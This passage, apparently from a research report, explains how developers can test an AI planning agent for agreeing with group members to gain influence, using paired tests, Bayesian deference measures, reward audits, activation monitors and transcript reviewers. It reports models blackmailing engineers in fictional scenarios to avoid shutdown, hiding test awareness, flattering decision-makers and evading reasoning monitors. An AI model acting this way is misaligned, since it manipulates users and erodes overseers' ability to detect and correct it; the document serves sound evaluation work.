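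Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints that have no real gap, using the usual 5% threshold and new chats each time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have a gap. Retesting with a second set of chats would expose most of these errors.

Nobody can write paired tests by hand for every fact about a user that might matter. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a separate model on a large collection of experiments so that it can answer questions about the model under study, such as whether that model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. This is a research plan, but it would suit the problem well because an agreement strategy may depend on a trait that the developer never thought to vary.

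### Swapping sides and waiting for a request

When two people disagree, the developer can keep the arguments the same and swap who makes them. In the first version, the treasurer argues for the small hall and the organiser for the large one. In the second, they exchange positions.

| Agent's support in the first version | Agent's support in the second version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer, for the small hall | Organiser, for the small hall | It prefers the small hall |
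| Treasurer, for the small hall | Treasurer, for the large hall | It favours the treasurer |
| Each person in turn | Each person in turn | It agrees with whoever it is answering |

The developer should also change who speaks first, since a model might favour the latest message. The ELEPHANT study retold a quarrel from the other side in a separate chat. In a group test both people are present, so the agent may also support one openly and the other in a private message. The developer therefore needs to score the public and private messages together.

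A long test continues until the agent has a reason to use the trust it has earned. Other language models play the members of the planning group, who discuss the hall, the poster and the date before the ticketing decision comes up. Across runs, the developer varies whether the agent learns about its commission before the first message, after the first week, or never.

In the last two versions, the agent does not yet know about any commission in the first week, so it should agree about as much in one as in the other. If it agrees more in the first version, knowing about the commission made it more agreeable. This is better evidence of a purpose than any amount of warm language in a single transcript.

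However, if training with rewards for whole conversations has taught a model to praise first in every case, the design can miss this behaviour, because the model would be equally agreeable in all three versions. To catch it, the developer can compare the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage of training.

Long tests take more resources than single questions. Simulated members may also give in to the agent more easily than people do, so tests that use them are better for measuring what the agent does than how much influence it gains.

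### Separating deference from reasonable updating

The treasurer has seen the accounts, so they may deserve more agreement than a stranger. Atwell and colleagues' BASIL method separates deference to the user from the weight that a model would give to anyone's opinion. It does not need a correct answer, so it can be used for moral judgements and planning decisions.

The researchers first ask the model how probable a claim X is. They then ask how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence:

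P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × (1 − P(X))].

Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to the small hall being big enough. The evidence is that early registrations are slow, to which the model assigns a probability of 50% if the hall is big enough and 25% if it is not. By these figures, the probability that the hall is big enough should now be 75%, since 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

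The researchers next ask the model for its actual estimate of the probability that the hall is big enough. They ask when nobody has an opinion, when a named person believes it is big enough, and when the user believes it is. Suppose the model answers 75%, 80% and 90%. The rise to 80% may be reasonable, because another person's opinion is some evidence. The rise from 80% to 90% is harder to defend, because the only change is that the user now holds the opinion.

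BASIL expresses these shifts as changes in the logarithm of the odds. In the example, the last step is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.81, so the odds have multiplied by 2.25. The table gives average shifts for real models on three tasks: predicting how conversations will end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether they are culturally acceptable.

| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
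|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on its most consistent answers | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Every model gave extra weight to the user. The last row shows an attempt to fix this, in which Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest model on the answers that best fitted Bayes' rule. The extra weight almost disappeared, but the model now moved much further towards a third person's opinion, and its total shift fell by only a third. A developer who tracked only the last column would think the problem was nearly solved, even though the model might have become easier for everyone else in a planning group to sway.

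Deference can also improve an answer by accident. If a model reacts too weakly to evidence, a user who happens to lean in the right direction will push it closer to the estimate its own figures imply. Atwell and colleagues found this in nearly all such cases. Measuring only error could therefore hide the deference, so developers should also measure how far the model's estimate shifts.

BASIL's results depend on how researchers ask for a probability. Models' answers fitted Bayes' rule much less well when researchers asked how often they would give an answer in ten attempts than when researchers asked for a direct estimate. BASIL also measures only stated probabilities, so it would miss praise for a poster. Its third person is only a name in the prompt. To adapt it to a group, researchers could attribute the opinion first to the member who will choose the ticketing company and then to one who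 will not, while giving both the same information.

### Checking whether training rewards agreement

Tests on a checkpoint measure what a model has already learned, but a developer can predict what it will learn next by auditing the rewards. Sharma et al. and Shapira et al. audited rewards for single replies and found that reward models sometimes score agreement higher than correction. An audit for a strategy of agreeing to gain influence has to cover whole conversations.

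Suppose an agent earns one point in training whenever a simulated group signs with its ticketing company. In the training records, groups signed 40% of the time when the agent had praised their early plans and 30% of the time when it had not. Early praise therefore came with an extra 0.10 points on average, although no one intended to reward it. Training that makes an agent repeat whatever preceded a high reward will tend to make such praise more common.

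The agent may have praised groups that were easier to persuade anyway. To check, the developer can continue a conversation many times from the same point, half the time after an endorsement and half after a neutral reply. If the endorsement still leads to more signatures, the agent is earning reward by agreeing. Simulated members may like praise more than people do, but this matters less here than in the long tests, because the agent learns from the simulated members' reactions.

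An audit of training data should also look for gaps. Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, since nearly all the relevant training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. A model trained only on private chats may have a similar gap when it joins a group.

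The reward model may have the same gap. Kutasov and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's own reward model to select good examples for training against blackmail and similar behaviour. This worked worse than having a language model check that the assistant had behaved well, and they believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Before relying on a reward model to score replies in group chats, developers should find out how many group chats were in its training data and whether the raters could also see the private messages.

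### Measuring agreement inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, represent a character trait as a direction in these numbers. To find the direction for sycophancy, researchers instruct the model to answer questions sycophantically, then instruct it not to, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. During training, they can measure how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction. They can also estimate before training whether a set of examples would push a model that way.

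A monitor that uses a single direction for sycophancy may be too coarse. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the others. Tracking them separately would be useful here, because an agent that agrees without giving compliments may earn more trust than one that flatters.

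Training could also change a model's sycophancy without moving it far along the direction that developers monitor. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes experiments that pushed models along directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. These directions pointed a different way from one built specifically for sycophancy, but the best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. This does not prove that the models have several separate mechanisms for sycophancy, but it is a reason to check a monitor's readings against behaviour.

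Wang and colleagues followed the effect of a user's opinion through a model's layers, the successive steps of its computation. At each layer, they worked out which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the user's wrong answer at around layer 19, about the same depth at which it came to favour the correct answer when no opinion was given. The method can distinguish a model that overrides an answer it has learned from one that never learned it. It is less helpful for the choice of a hall, where there may be no correct answer to compare.

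Readings from a single conversation can be very noisy. In the two-model conversations that Simhi and colleagues studied, the internal signal of agreement changed direction at 54% to 71% of turns on average, far more often than the models' stated opinions changed. This noise matters less when a developer compares checkpoints, because averaging over 100 conversations reduces random variation to a tenth. But the developer could not use such a signal to show that the planning agent was insincere in a particular reply to the treasurer.

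Newer tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two models together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for every test described so far, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

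A developer could use the same tool when the planning agent endorses the small hall, and check whether the description mentions the commission. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a suspicious description is a lead to check by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with theirs.

Another approach is to examine what training has changed in a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons, the small units of a network, before and after fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. An agreement strategy might be harder to find this way, because most models can already express agreement and training may change only whom they agree with.

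Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, but it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include the need to catch and explain misbehaviour in current models, and a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will come to reveal less of it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar turn towards practical problems in December 2025. For now, internal measurements are best used to choose which conversations and checkpoints to study more closely.

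### Reviewing whole conversations

A language model can read far more transcripts than people can, and can read each one in full. It will probably do better if a developer asks it specific questions than if they just ask whether the agent was manipulative. For each member of the planning group, it could report which opinions the agent endorsed, whether any of those endorsements conflicted, and what the agent later asked that member to do.

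A reviewer could also try to guess who holds power by reading only the agent's messages from the first week and naming the member who will later choose the ticketing company. With five members, it would be right 20% of the time by chance. If it is right in 35% of 200 chats, the agent's messages must differ according to who will decide. For this test to work, the developer would have to assign the decision to a member at random and remove obvious clues, such as a question about tickets.

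Even an accurate reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agreement strategy occurs in 1% of conversations, and the reviewer catches 90% of these cases but also flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement strategy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No agreement strategy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

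Only 90 of the 585 alerts (about 15%) are correct. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy checked these alerts and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the alerts it confirmed would be correct. Two copies of the same model would probably share many of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

For comparison, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after replying. Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At these rates, there would be far fewer false alarms in the example, and 44% of the alerts would be correct.

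But Zhang and colleagues were looking for misuse by people, which is often visible in what a user requests. A model that judges its own agreement may make the same mistake twice, endorsing a weak plan and then approving the endorsement. It would also need access to the agent's private chats to detect that the agent had promised its support to both sides.

A developer can check whether training is making the behaviour more common by comparing the overall rate of alerts between checkpoints. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.85% of conversations. If the behaviour doubled to 2%, it would flag 6.7%. A standard statistical test would detect this rise only about 12% of the time with 1,000 conversations from each checkpoint, and about 70% of the time with 10,000. The comparison also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, but it may change if training changes the model's tone.

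### Tests with three or more participants

Researchers have tried some of these methods in groups. Yao and colleagues used automated review, with GPT-5-mini scoring the sycophancy of agents in debates between two or three participants. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether models kept their priorities stable when several simulated users disagreed. These studies concerned conformity and conflicting instructions, and neither tested whether an agent was more likely to agree early on with someone who would later make a decision than with someone who would not.

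The Bayesian and internal measurements described here come from smaller settings. Atwell and colleagues only mentioned a third person in the prompt, Wang and colleagues tested one user at a time, and Simhi and colleagues paired two models. Their results may not carry over to a chat where the agent must consider several people at once.

A group also allows a stronger paired test. The developer can write five versions of each chat, giving a different member the power to choose the ticketing company in each. If the agent agrees more with whichever member has this power, the members' personalities and opinions cannot explain the pattern. Running each version with and without private messages would show whether the agent hides its support from the rest of the group.

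### When training hides what a test measures

If a developer finds a gap in a paired test and trains the model until the gap disappears, the training may remove the evidence but leave most of the behaviour in place. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem with the blackmail scenarios and similar tests.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations like those in the tests. Its rate of misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so the tests had become a poor measure of how the model behaved elsewhere.

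Training on a different set of examples, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also worked better in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues think that lessons from explanations of why an action is right carry over to new situations better than lessons from examples of good behaviour.

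These experiments concerned blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, so they do not show how training against an agreement strategy would turn out. A model trained on planning chats might learn to treat treasurers and organisers alike but still flatter whoever controls the budget in a hospital. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training, set them in different kinds of groups and change the wording. They could also train the planning agent on explanations of why telling two people that their plans conflict serves them better than praising both.

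Just choosing between checkpoints by their test scores can also make a test misleading. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true gap of 17 points, and each measurement has the standard error of 4.5 points from the first example. The lowest of the 20 measured gaps will average between 8 and 9 points. A developer who releases that checkpoint because of its score will think the problem has halved when it hasn't changed. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new chats would correct the mistake.

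Developers also look for signs of purpose in a model's visible reasoning, the notes that many models write before they answer. If the planning agent wrote that it should support the treasurer now because of the ticketing decision, its purpose would be clear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of evidence as promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile.

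Monitoring a model's written reasoning has since become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

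Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could make the behaviour harder to detect, because the model might learn to leave out the incriminating sentence and still praise the treasurer. Even without such training, an agent that agrees from habit may have no plan to write down. If the notes never mention the commission, the developer cannot tell whether the agent has no purpose or has one it does not state.
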